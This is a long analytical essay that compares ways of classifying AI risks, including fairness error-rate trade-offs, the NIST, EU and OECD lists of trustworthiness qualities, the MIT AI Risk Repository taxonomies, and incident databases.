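Suppose a group has N people. Then pN of them would reoffend, and the software correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 0.8, for instance, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of people whom the software wrongly flags. The false positive rate is this number divided by the (1 − p)N people who would not reoffend, and N cancels out:

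FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor depends only on the base rate. So if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the software never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly.

Here is an example with 100 people in each group, a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

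| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Missed | 10 | 4 |
| Would not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| PPV | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| FNR | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| FPR | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The company that made this software could truthfully say that a flag means the same thing in both groups, since 80% of the people flagged in each would reoffend, but a defendant from group A would also be right to object that people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. A real dispute like this began in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica criticised a tool called COMPAS for its unequal false positive rates and its maker defended it by citing its similar precision for Black and white defendants.

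Equalising the false positive rates in the example would mean more errors or unequal precision. To lower group A's rate to 5% at the same precision, the software would have to miss 80% of the people in the group who would reoffend, instead of 20%. To raise group B's rate to 20% without missing more reoffenders, it would have to flag 12 more people who would not reoffend, and only half of its flags in that group would then be correct. A better model for group A could reach a false positive rate of 5% while still missing only 20% of reoffenders. But precision would be about 94% in group A and 80% in group B, so flagged people in group A would be more likely to reoffend than those in group B.

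No test can show which of these outcomes is best. That depends on how bad it is to flag someone wrongly compared with missing someone who goes on to commit a crime, and this depends on what the court does with the flag. If a flag leads to an offer of counselling, a high false positive rate may be tolerable, but if it leads to months in jail before trial, it probably isn't. The developer does not control how the court uses the flag, and may not know.

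This is a problem for NIST's original classes because the conflict is between the false positive rate, the false negative rate and precision. NIST's drafts list all three as measures of accuracy, which was the first of the technical characteristics. Classing fairness as a guiding principle therefore does not keep the dispute out of the technical class. A developer who wants to report that a system is equally accurate for everyone has to choose a meaning of "equally accurate", and the choice favours some people over others.

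The inputs also involve social judgements. Courts do not observe reoffending directly, so they usually rely on records such as new arrests, which also reflect where the police patrol and whom they stop. The base rates in a table like this one may therefore be wrong in ways that differ between the groups. Filling in the table also requires someone to record each person's group. As NIST noted in 2021, checking for fairness often requires data that some people consider private, so it can mean giving up some privacy.

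Even equal error rates might not make a system fair. In March NIST remarked that a system can do harm simply by existing. Google objected, arguing that harm comes from how people design, deploy and use a system, and gave the example of facial recognition, which can unlock a phone or track a criminal suspect. In August NIST used a less provocative example, in which a system's predictions are roughly balanced across groups but people with disabilities cannot use it.

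### Dividing the work instead of the risks

Someone could accept all of this and still defend the split. Even if no risk is purely technical, a company has to divide up its work, and engineers and lawyers are good at different things. On this view, calling a risk "technical" only means that engineers should deal with it first. IBM has not followed NIST and has kept its non-technical category.

This defence seems right about many simple cases. Engineers should lead on a model that crashes when it receives an empty file, and lawyers on a restrictive licence. The split is more doubtful for risks that need both technical and non-technical expertise, such as users' over-reliance on AI and inadequate testing.

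Over-reliance means that people accept a system's output when they should question it. Suppose a model reads 100 medical scans and gets 10 wrong. A doctor who checks its work carefully might catch 8 errors, while a doctor who has come to trust it might catch 2. If the doctors introduce no errors of their own, patients receive 2 wrong results in the first case and 8 in the second. The model is 90% accurate in both cases, so an engineer who tested only the model would find no difference.

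Engineers can still do a lot about over-reliance. They can change how the software displays its advice and measure how often doctors overrule it. The August draft recommends collecting this data, along with the doctors' reasons. But engineers cannot control every cause. A doctor with five minutes for each scan may accept bad advice however well the software displays it. NIST observes that the experts who are supposed to oversee an AI system often had no role in developing it and may not be able to oversee it properly. It adds that an organisation needs to understand how far its staff are empowered and encouraged to challenge the system.

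Assigning over-reliance to one department would therefore leave out part of the solution. Engineers working alone might add warnings that busy doctors learn to ignore, while hospital managers might run a training course on a confusing display that the developer could have fixed in a week. Microsoft had a similar fear, that developers and deployers would each attend to only one kind of risk.

The division of labour works better for inadequate testing. IBM classes this as non-technical, under governance, although engineers write and run most tests. This makes sense because people who build a model have an incentive to believe that their tests were thorough, and they may have the same blind spots in testing the model as they had in designing it. It helps if someone else is responsible for questioning the tests.

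That person will still need technical help. A compliance officer can see that a test report is missing, but may not be able to tell whether the test data resemble the cases the system will handle in use. Microsoft recommended drawing these data from the place where an organisation will use the system, and testing under operational conditions before deployment as well as during development. The deployer may be the only one with such data. Google told NIST that a provider often lacks the operational data needed to monitor a system once another company is using it. BSA described the reverse problem, in which a company that buys a system has no access to information held by whoever trained the model.

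Both cases suggest dividing the tasks within each risk rather than the risks themselves. For the court's software, a statistician could calculate the error rates and explain which of them cannot be equal. Judges or legislators could decide which matters most, and the developer could then adjust the threshold for a flag. This keeps measuring separate from choosing, but every serious risk needs both, so a catalogue would have to list several responsible people under each entry instead of placing it under one heading.

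A published taxonomy could not specify who is responsible for every risk. BSA advised NIST against strictly separating the responsibilities of developers and deployers, because the right division depends on the model and on how far the deployer can customise or retrain it. A hospital that uses a finished product through a web page can do little about its accuracy except test it and stop using it, but one that retrains the same model on its own scans has taken over part of the developer's job.

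## Sorting risks by the qualities of a trustworthy system

NIST replaced its three classes with a single list that sorts risks by the quality a system lacks. For example, a tool that marks down women's résumés lacks fairness, and a chatbot that repeats a stranger's medical history lacks privacy. NIST calls these qualities trustworthiness characteristics and says that neglecting them can make harm more likely and more severe.

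### Three official lists

Three lists of this kind have official standing. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) contain seven requirements. An expert group finished the guidelines after receiving more than 500 comments on its first draft. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) followed about six weeks later with five principles, which member governments revised in May 2024. 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, now endorse these principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the final framework, describes seven characteristics.

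The table shows where each quality belongs in the three lists.

| Quality | EU expert group | OECD (as revised in 2024) | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working as intended | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Valid and reliable |
| Safety | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Safe |
| Security | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Secure and resilient |
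| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Privacy-enhanced |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Transparency | Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Accountable and transparent |
| Explainability | Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Explainable and interpretable |
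| Accountability | Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Human agency and oversight | A requirement of its own | A safeguard for human rights | No heading |
| Environmental well-being | Environmental and societal well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No heading |

The first eight qualities appear in all three lists, though often under different headings. NIST and the EU experts would class a privacy leak and a discrimination complaint as failures of two separate qualities, while the OECD would class both as failures of one principle.

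Only the EU experts make human agency a separate requirement. The OECD mentions it as one of the safeguards for human rights, and NIST mostly discusses it as a safety measure that lets people step in or shut a system down. The risk that doctors trust a model's advice too readily therefore clearly fits under human agency in the EU list. In NIST's list, it would probably fall under validity, because NIST wants measures of accuracy to consider how people and AI perform together.

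Environmental well-being also has its own heading only in the EU list. The OECD includes it in a broad principle about growth and well-being. NIST's definition of safety covers systems that endanger the environment, but this seems to refer more to accidents such as chemical spills than to the electricity a model uses every day.

Even the terms these frameworks share can have different meanings. Suppose a bank tells a woman that software rejected her loan application and lists the data the software used, but nobody can work out how the model combined them. NIST separates transparency, which concerns what happened, from explainability, which concerns how the system reached its decision. Under those definitions, the bank could be transparent even though the model is unexplainable. The EU experts treat explainability as part of transparency, so by their definition the bank would fall short on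 transparency. The OECD wants people to receive information about the factors behind a decision "where feasible and useful", so the bank might still meet its standard.

The EU experts also use "robust" in two senses. One of their seven requirements is technical robustness, but when they call for AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, the word also covers a system's social environment.

The lists may be diverging. In 2024 the OECD added text on misinformation and an explicit reference to environmental sustainability. A little over a year later, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. The online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) mentions this instruction and a revision in progress, which NIST had not published by August 2026.

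None of the seven characteristics is named after the topics the White House singled out, so the headings may well stay. The passage on fairness, which refers to equity and to people without good access to digital technology, seems more likely to change. NIST has kept the general approach. In April 2026 it proposed a companion document for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, that still starts from the idea that AI systems must be trustworthy.

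### From a quality to a test

It is easier to design a system to have a quality than to avoid every possible harm. NIST takes its definition of reliability from an international technical specification, which defines it as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A company can turn this definition into a requirement by filling in the details. For example, it might require its hiring tool to give the same application the same score every time, for a year, as long as the application is in English. A tester can then submit 1,000 applications twice and count how many scores change.

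Qualities that don't convert so neatly can still be turned into questions. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) turns the seven EU requirements into a checklist of questions that an organisation can use to work out what risks a proposed system might generate and how to reduce them.

Legislators can use qualities as well. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) lists the duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on providers of high-risk systems, which begin to apply in December 2027. They include human oversight, transparency towards the organisations that use a system, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, all of which have counterparts in the experts' list. Environmental well-being has no counterpart among these duties, possibly because a regulator can check a system's accuracy more easily than its contribution to society's well-being.

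The lists also bring ethical and engineering concerns together. A developer who consults NIST's list about error rates and a lawyer who consults it about accountability will both find reliability, privacy and accountability there. This was part of what commenters wanted when they asked NIST to drop its three classes.

NIST's list no longer has classes, but it has some structure. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, since a clear explanation of a wrong prediction is of little use. It draws accountability and transparency alongside the others because they relate to all of them. A transparent system can still be inaccurate or unfair, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether an opaque system is either. Transparency is therefore partly a means of checking for the other qualities, and its absence is a different kind of risk from the absence of a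 quality such as safety.

The main weakness of this case is that many of the qualities are vague. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability as hard to measure and open to different interpretations. It also warns of ambiguity when people translate regulation into the language of computer science. As with "privacy", a company that reports testing for transparency may therefore mean several things.

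One failure can also show the lack of several qualities. Amazon's recruitment tool was unfair to women, and it was also invalid because it marked down applicants for reasons unrelated to how well they could do the job. If Amazon had relied on it, rejected applicants could have complained about transparency and accountability too. Lists of qualities therefore do badly on the test of avoiding overlap between categories. The OECD seems to accept this, since it describes its principles as complementary and wants them considered as a whole.

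### Systems that work well and still do harm

Some risks do not seem to involve a missing quality. A fraudster who wants a language model to write convincing fake letters from a bank needs the model to be accurate and reliable, so his victims would be safer if it were worse.

Defenders of the approach can reply that such a model lacks another quality, resistance to misuse. NIST's account of resilience covers abuse and misuse of a model. The OECD's 2024 revision calls for safeguards against intentional misuse, and its principle on robustness applies to foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. The reply is sound in the fraudster's case, because a developer can train a model to refuse a fraudster's requests and test how often it does.

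Sorting risks by the qualities of a trustworthy system works less well when the harm comes from how a customer uses the system. Suppose a government buys an accurate face-recognition system and uses it to identify people at a peaceful protest. The system does what its developer promised, and it may be secure, well documented and equally accurate for everyone. The government is at fault, so the natural remedy is to limit what the government may do.

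The OECD can deal with this case better than NIST because its list is only partly about systems. Several of its principles apply to "AI actors", the organisations and people who develop or run AI, and one is that these actors should respect human rights. The closest NIST comes to this is making all AI actors jointly responsible for deciding whether AI is an appropriate tool. This advice is sensible but is not one of the seven characteristics, so a company that worked through only the list could miss it.

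Harms that arise from many systems together are even harder to sort this way. Five employers might each use a hiring tool that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the tools make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject the same qualified person is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five employers use the same tool and it scores that person the same way each time, the chance is one in ten. Testing any single tool would show the same error rate in both cases.

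NIST acknowledges that risks can emerge from a system's interactions with other AI systems, but none of its characteristics covers them. The EU experts and the OECD can place such risks under their headings on well-being, although an employer could not discover them by examining its own tool. Energy use fits the approach better, because each developer can measure and reduce its own share. The difficulty therefore seems to lie less in the size of an effect than in whether it can be divided into contributions from each system.

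### When qualities conflict

Improving one quality can make another worse. NIST gives several examples. The model that predicts best may be harder to interpret, and making a system easier to interpret can conflict with privacy. Techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which may affect fairness. Accuracy and robustness can also conflict.

Conflicts can even arise within one quality, as the dispute over COMPAS showed for fairness. AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a response to the draft EU guidelines, concludes that the people responsible should choose openly which kind of bias to accept.

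These conflicts matter most when someone must decide whether to release a system. Suppose an assessor scores two hiring tools from 0 to 100 on three qualities, with a pass mark of 60.

| | Accuracy | Fairness | Explainability | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 90 | 80 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Tool B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

Both tools pass if the average counts, with A ahead, but only B passes if the lowest score counts. The two rules also reward different improvements. Raising A's accuracy from 90 to 100 would lift its average by about 3 points but leave its lowest score at 40, so a developer has no reason to make that improvement under the second rule.

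An assessor could use a weighted average instead. With 60% of the weight on explainability and 20% on each of the other qualities, A scores 18 + 16 + 24 = 58 and fails. This may be right if rejected applicants have a legal right to an explanation, but it is hard to justify choosing 60% over 50%, and with 50% A would score 62.5 and pass.

Some of the scores also depend on the assessor's judgment. An accuracy score of 90 might mean that the tool was right about 90 applicants in 100, but an explainability score of 40 is an assessor's opinion of the explanations. Another assessor might reasonably have given the same explanations 60, and then A would pass under every one of these rules.

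NIST's guidance gives some support to both approaches. It describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which suggests the lowest-score rule. But it also tells organisations to balance the characteristics against one another, which would be unnecessary under a strict lowest-score rule. It adds that some characteristics matter more than others in a given setting and that they rarely all apply at once. NIST concedes that analysis can reveal a trade-off without showing how to resolve it, and says the resolution depends on the values at stake in each case.

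Other official frameworks have not solved the problem either. In 2025 researchers published a comparison of twelve frameworks for assessing AI risk, from governments, national standards bodies, industry associations and AI institutes around the world. They looked at how each framework defines risk, whether it quantifies risks, whether the system's use affects how an assessor combines them, and what guidance it gives on combining them or making trade-offs.

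Half of the frameworks give guidance on assigning numbers to at least some risks. Most of these numbers come from converting verbal ratings into points, such as one point for "little to no impact" on people's rights and two for "moderate". Far fewer frameworks explain how to combine the results, and the researchers found only three kinds of numerical rule: taking the highest risk score (equivalent to taking the lowest quality score in the example), averaging the scores, and adding some sets of scores while subtracting others. None of these rules adjusts the weights for how the system is used. Some frameworks do let the use affect how risks are balanced, but they give only general advice on how to do this.

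The researchers included only frameworks that give at least some guidance on combining risks, so the field as a whole is probably less developed than their sample. They also doubt that numbers alone could ever be enough for an assessment. Drivers at a public charging station for electric cars may need only a visible sticker to tell them about an AI estimate of charging time, and an assessor could measure the sticker's size and position. But doctors who use AI to classify strokes need detailed documentation of the system's limits, and an assessor would learn little about the quality of that documentation by counting its pages.

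The researchers recommend that experts in ethics, law and the relevant field set weights in advance for each type of use. An assessor could depart from these weights but would have to justify it. Setting weights in advance would make two stroke-detection systems easier to compare, and would stop a company from choosing weights that let its own product pass. It would not help much with a general-purpose model, which has no single use to base the weights on.

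Another possibility is to express every risk in the same terms. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance on technology risk in organisations, which recommends expressing risks from different domains in financial, mission and reputational terms. Executives could then compare a security flaw with an unfair hiring tool and decide where to spend money first. But the harm to the company may be far smaller than the harm to other people. An unfair hiring tool could look like a minor risk if only a few rejected applicants find out why they were rejected and sue.

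A simpler solution may be to set a separate minimum for each quality, such as 85 for accuracy, 75 for fairness and 50 for explainability. Tool A would fail on explainability and tool B on the other two. Nobody has to decide how many points of accuracy a point of fairness is worth, and each developer learns what to fix. But somebody still has to choose the minimums, and the qualities may conflict so badly that no available system meets every minimum. The employer would then have to relax a minimum or go without a tool.

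## Sorting risks by cause and by harm

Lists of qualities work poorly when people cause harm with a system that works as intended. Another approach classifies risks by their cause and by the harm that results. People who favour it usually want two separate classifications, because one cause can lead to several harms and one harm can have several causes. Training data with too few women might lead a hiring tool to reject them and a medical model to miss their illnesses. The hiring tool might also reject women because of a programming error or because the employer wants to hire only men.

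Causes and harms also matter to different people. An engineer needs to know the cause to prevent the next case, while a court needs to know the harm to compensate the victim.

### How the MIT team built two taxonomies

The most thorough attempt to sort AI risks by cause and by harm is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026. They wanted to create a common frame of reference for AI risks, but found that some existing schemes describe how, when or why a risk arises, while others list particular hazards and harms. Categories from one type of scheme often had no place for risks from the other, so the team built two taxonomies that people could use together.

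The searches and expert consultations produced 17,288 records. Two people screened the titles and abstracts using software that learned from their decisions and moved promising records to the top. They stopped when 50 records in a row were irrelevant, leaving 9,343 records unscreened.

This method saves a lot of time but can miss documents that the software ranks too low. The team had chosen four important papers as a check, and the software ranked one of them several thousand places down. They blamed a bug and switched to a different model, which brought up the missing paper almost immediately. They then read 91 documents in full. With later additions, the review includes 74 documents, from which they extracted 1,725 risks in their original wording.

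The researchers classified these risks using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers choose an existing scheme and try to sort the risks with it. They then look for themes among the risks that do not fit, change the categories and try again until the scheme works.

To classify causes, the team started with a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which combines two stages (before and after deployment) with four ways AI might become dangerous: on purpose, by mistake, through its environment or independently. The coders found "cause" too broad a heading because it seemed to include intent and timing, so they replaced it with "actor". An expert then objected that "actor" confuses AI agents with tools, since people use guns to kill but guns are not actors, and the team settled on "entity".

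For harms, they started with the six areas of a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues. When they tried it on the first 100 risks, they found it had no place for failures and limitations of AI systems, so they added a seventh area. In later rounds they added subdomains such as the welfare of AI systems.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that starting from an existing scheme creates a "lens". Six of their seven domains still closely resemble categories that Weidinger and colleagues designed for language models. A team with a different starting point might well have chosen different domains.

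### One risk on both taxonomies

The causal taxonomy consists of three questions, each with two main answers and an "other" category:

- **Entity:** does a human or an AI system cause the risk through a decision or action?
- **Intent:** is the outcome an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- **Timing:** does the risk occur before or after deployment?

The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

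| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
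| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Centralised power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

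A hiring tool that turns down qualified women belongs under unfair discrimination, whatever the reason for its behaviour. Its causal code depends on how someone describes the risk. Applying the MIT definitions to three descriptions might give these results:

| Description | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool picks up a bias from incomplete data and rejects qualified women | AI | Unintentional | After deployment |
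| Developers carelessly train the tool on unrepresentative applications | Human | Unintentional | Before deployment |
| Developers program the tool to reject women | Human | Intentional | Before deployment |

An employer could respond to the first description by monitoring the tool's decisions, a developer could respond to the second by checking the data, and a regulator could respond to the third by enforcing discrimination law. The domain alone would not help anyone choose between these responses, and the causal code alone would not be enough, because "human, unintentional, before deployment" also describes a coding error that exposes medical records.

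### Whom the literature blames

The team could classify 1,480 of the 1,725 risks by cause. The shares for each question were as follows.

| Question | First answer | Second answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI: 42% | Human: 38% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional: 35% | Unintentional: 35% | 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment: 13% | After deployment: 62% | 25% |

In the most common combination, which covers 18% of the risks, a human intentionally causes harm after deployment, such as a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam messages. In the second most common, which covers 14%, an AI system unintentionally causes harm after deployment, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

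These percentages are based on how often the documents mention each kind of risk. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks are, so if ten documents mention plagiarism and one mentions an engineered pandemic, plagiarism counts ten times as much. Three of the 74 documents are closely related papers by Weidinger and colleagues, so some of their risks probably count three times.

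The 62% figure therefore does not show that most of the danger comes after deployment. People may find it easier to imagine a product going wrong than a mistake in a laboratory. Slattery and colleagues still think the imbalance may deserve attention, because too much focus on deployed systems could lead people to overlook threats from development.

The figures also depend on how authors describe risks. Coders recorded the cause that each document presented and tried not to add their own interpretation. For unfair discrimination, they attributed 71% of the risks to AI and only 13% to humans. Yet the team's summary emphasises that people program these systems, supply the training data and decide how to process it. The first two descriptions of the hiring tool could easily refer to the same product, and an author who writes that "AI discriminates" may be using shorthand for a series of human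 decisions.

This is a problem for one use that Slattery and colleagues suggest, in which regulators could address risks attributed to humans through training requirements and risks attributed to AI through technical standards. A regulator who relied on the figures would address discrimination mainly through technical standards, even though training the people who choose the data might work just as well.

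### Where causes and effects still mix

Gipiškis and colleagues object that the two MIT taxonomies do not cleanly separate cause from effect, because some of the domains, such as system safety, failures and limitations, are also causes. For instance, if a self-driving car hits a pedestrian because it lacks robustness, the lack of robustness is a cause of the injury. The domain for malicious actors seems to have the same problem, since it is partly about who causes the damage.

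Slattery and colleagues describe the domains as covering both hazards and harms, but they also present the taxonomy as a classification of risks by their effects. A reader who took the second description literally would have trouble placing the pedestrian's broken leg.

The mixture caused problems when people began to classify real incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* explains that the domain taxonomy has no specific categories for some harms that policymakers care about, such as death, financial loss and property damage. The classification tool therefore needed an additional scale for the severity of harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* now distinguishes ten types of harm and scores their impact from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

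Gipiškis and colleagues instead suggest one taxonomy for harms and another for risk sources. They divide harms into direct harms and "negative externalities". Direct harms come from what an AI system produces or does, and they fall into four groups: operational failures, dangerous content, damage to society, and violations of laws or rights. If a woman loses a job through discrimination, that harm would fall in the last group. Externalities include pollution from making and running computer hardware, and wider effects such as inequality between companies.

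They classify risk sources along five dimensions. Entity, intent and stage closely resemble the MIT questions, and the other two are new:

- **Failure dynamics:** did one part fail, or did the harm come from parts interacting? In the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, several trading algorithms each worked as intended, but their interactions helped to cause the crash.
- **Technical attributes:** is the AI dangerous because of what it can do, such as designing a biological weapon, or because of what it can't do, such as recognising an object in the road?

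The extra dimensions are useful because they point to different remedies. A company might check the identity of customers who want to use a dangerous capability, but this wouldn't help with a car that can't recognise a cyclist. The boundaries are still not sharp. As Gipiškis and colleagues note, a model that makes up a false story could be showing an ability to write fiction or an inability to tell the truth.

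Their list of harms also includes some causes, such as cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and deepfakes, which are ways of hurting people rather than the resulting damage. A cyberattack on a hospital might kill a patient or only delay some appointments. Mixing causes with harms may be impossible to avoid completely while using familiar words, since "fraud", for example, refers both to a trick and to the victim's loss.

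Gipiškis and colleagues think no way of organising risk sources is obviously best, and that a complete list matters more than a well-organised one. This seems right for a checklist, where a repeated entry wastes a few minutes. It is less convincing for anyone who wants to count risks or incidents, because they might count the same problem twice, once as a cause and once as a harm.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between human and AI is also too simple, because many risks, such as doctors' overreliance on a model, emerge from interactions between people and AI systems. The literature is split on these risks. The team attributed 45% of the risks from overreliance to humans, 23% to AI and 32% to "other".

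The "other" category does not solve the problem because it combines risks that arise from interactions with risks that have no specified cause. Gipiškis and colleagues have a separate category for combinations of humans and AI, which is clearer. But a coder who knew a case well might put almost everything there, since people always build the system and decide to use it. This suggests that the entity question works best as a rough label for a short description, and that investigating a real accident requires more detail.

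Slattery and colleagues also concede that their timing categories can overlap, because companies often retrain and update a model after releasing it. A fault introduced by an update occurs both during development and after deployment.

### Risks, mechanisms and causes

Galdon Clavell and colleagues separate mechanisms from both risks and causes, because two levels may not be enough for someone who has to test a system. A list with only the risk "discrimination" and the cause "biased data" would not show a tester which mechanisms to look for.

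For example, one of the four mechanisms in the Eticas entry on discrimination is intersectional unfairness, which affects people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for jobs, and a tool selects the following numbers from each group.

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 30 | 70 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants | 70 | 30 | 100 of 200 |
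| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Black women are less than half as likely to be selected as Black men or white women. A tester who compared only women with men, and Black applicants with white applicants, would miss this, because each of those four groups has a selection rate of 50%. A tester whose list of risks includes intersectional unfairness will know to compare groups defined by both race and gender.

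Another mechanism in the entry, barriers for people with disabilities, needs a different kind of test, because selection rates would not show that some blind people gave up when their screen-reading software couldn't handle the application form.

Mechanisms that lead to the same harm can also have different remedies. A model might leak personal data because it memorised them during training, or because one user entered them and the model later revealed them to another. Removing personal data from the training set would help only with memorisation. Eticas tests the two mechanisms separately and judges memorisation more strictly, partly because users do not know that the model holds the data.

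Eticas also lists leaks between customers who share a system, though it does not yet have a test for these leaks. Listing them is a good idea because a client can see that nobody has checked for them.

The separation is harder to judge across the whole taxonomy because Eticas publishes full lists of mechanisms for only a few examples and keeps the rest private. The published entry on discrimination contains a doubtful case. It describes accessibility barriers as design that excludes people with disabilities, which sounds at least as much like a cause of unequal outcomes as a form they take. The label may not matter to a tester, since the test is the same either way, but it would change a count of causes.

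### Starting from recorded incidents

The MIT taxonomies come from documents about what could go wrong. Other researchers have started from reports of what has gone wrong. Abercrombie and colleagues based their taxonomy on the records of AIAAIC, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems. It has nine types of harm, which they divide into 69 more specific ones:

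- **Harms mainly to particular people or organisations:** autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, and financial and business.
- **Harms that are often wider:** human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental.

(The two groups are only for convenience here. Abercrombie and colleagues simply list the nine types.)

The taxonomy deliberately leaves out causes, so people can use it without understanding the technology, and it does not become obsolete when the technology changes. Annotators can record as many harms as they find in an incident, so a discriminatory hiring tool could come under both human rights and financial harm. The MIT coders, by contrast, choose one domain for each risk.

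Annotators also label each harm as actual if the reports explicitly state that it happened, or potential if they suggest it is reasonably likely. In the Amazon case, lost jobs would probably count as a potential harm, because it is unclear whether any woman missed out on a job.

Members of the working group that wrote the taxonomy tested it over nine rounds in early 2024, producing more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not yet know how well it would work for people less familiar with it.

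Slattery and colleagues coded this taxonomy and found nothing that belonged in their domain for system safety, failures and limitations. This somewhat supports the criticism by Gipiškis and colleagues, since a domain made up largely of causes should be empty for a taxonomy that includes only harms. But Abercrombie and colleagues also focused on near-term harms, which may have excluded parts of that domain anyway.

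The AI Incident Database covers causes as well, by applying several taxonomies to its records. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) identifies the two most prominent as the AI Harm Taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and the GMF taxonomy of goals, methods and failures. According to the database's *List of taxonomies*, the CSET taxonomy classifies harms relevant to public policy. Its fields include the sector where the system was used and the basis on which harm was unevenly distributed, such as sex for a hiring tool. GMF has fields for the system's goal, the kind of AI and the technical failure.

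A researcher could investigate which technical failures most often lead to discrimination in hiring by combining the two taxonomies, since neither is enough alone. The technical failure is likely to be the least reliable part of the data because coders often have to infer it.

CSET and AIAAIC also define harm differently. Abercrombie and colleagues found that CSET's taxonomy lacks three of their own nine types of harm: loss of autonomy, psychological harm and reputational harm. The humiliation of someone shown in a fake sexual image would therefore be easier to classify under AIAAIC's scheme. They warn that such differences make the two databases' outputs inconsistent.

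Some newer taxonomies are designed to record several aspects of each incident. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes one by Li and colleagues, who analysed 499 incidents involving generative AI and sorted them by the type of harm, how it occurred and who experienced it.

Basing a taxonomy on events keeps it close to things that have hurt people, and can reveal where the literature has a different emphasis. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?* describes using a language model to classify 1,600 reports from the AI Incident Database, partly with the MIT taxonomies. The repository found that the shares of incidents attributed to humans and to intentional action have both risen every year since 2021. By contrast, the literature mentions AI as the cause slightly more often than it mentions humans.

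Deliberate misuse may be causing a growing share of the harm from AI. But journalists may also have become more interested in scams and deepfakes, or these may be easier to recognise than a faulty credit score. The trend is therefore better evidence about reported incidents than about all the harm that AI causes.

Starting from events also misses harms that have not happened yet. An incident database would not include a pandemic engineered with AI until one had occurred, which is too late to start preparing. AIAAIC's "potential" label helps only a little, because annotators apply it to the likely consequences of incidents already reported.

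The other disadvantage is that many harms go unreported. Abercrombie and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to disclose harms when doing so could lead to lawsuits or damage their reputation. AIAAIC relies on sources such as news stories, research and legal documents. Members of the public often don't report harms themselves, and a rejected applicant, for example, may not know that software scored her.

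The number of records can be very misleading if some harms are much easier to notice than others. Suppose hiring tools unfairly reject 1,000 people and deepfakes humiliate 40, but a public database includes only 1% of the rejections and 50% of the deepfakes. It would contain 10 rejections and 20 deepfakes, so deepfakes would look twice as common even though rejections were 25 times as common.

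## Sorting risks by scale: what counts as systemic

Incident databases work best for harms to particular people at a particular time. If AI slowly reduced the demand for junior staff across an economy, there might never be an incident to report, because each employer would hire slightly fewer people each year and every program would work as its maker intended. Some taxonomies therefore put risks to society at large in a separate category, called *systemic*.

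### Harms that no single system reveals

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) gives a widely cited definition, the risk that an entire system breaks down rather than individual parts of it. In the bank runs of the 1930s, for instance, local failures set off others across the financial system.

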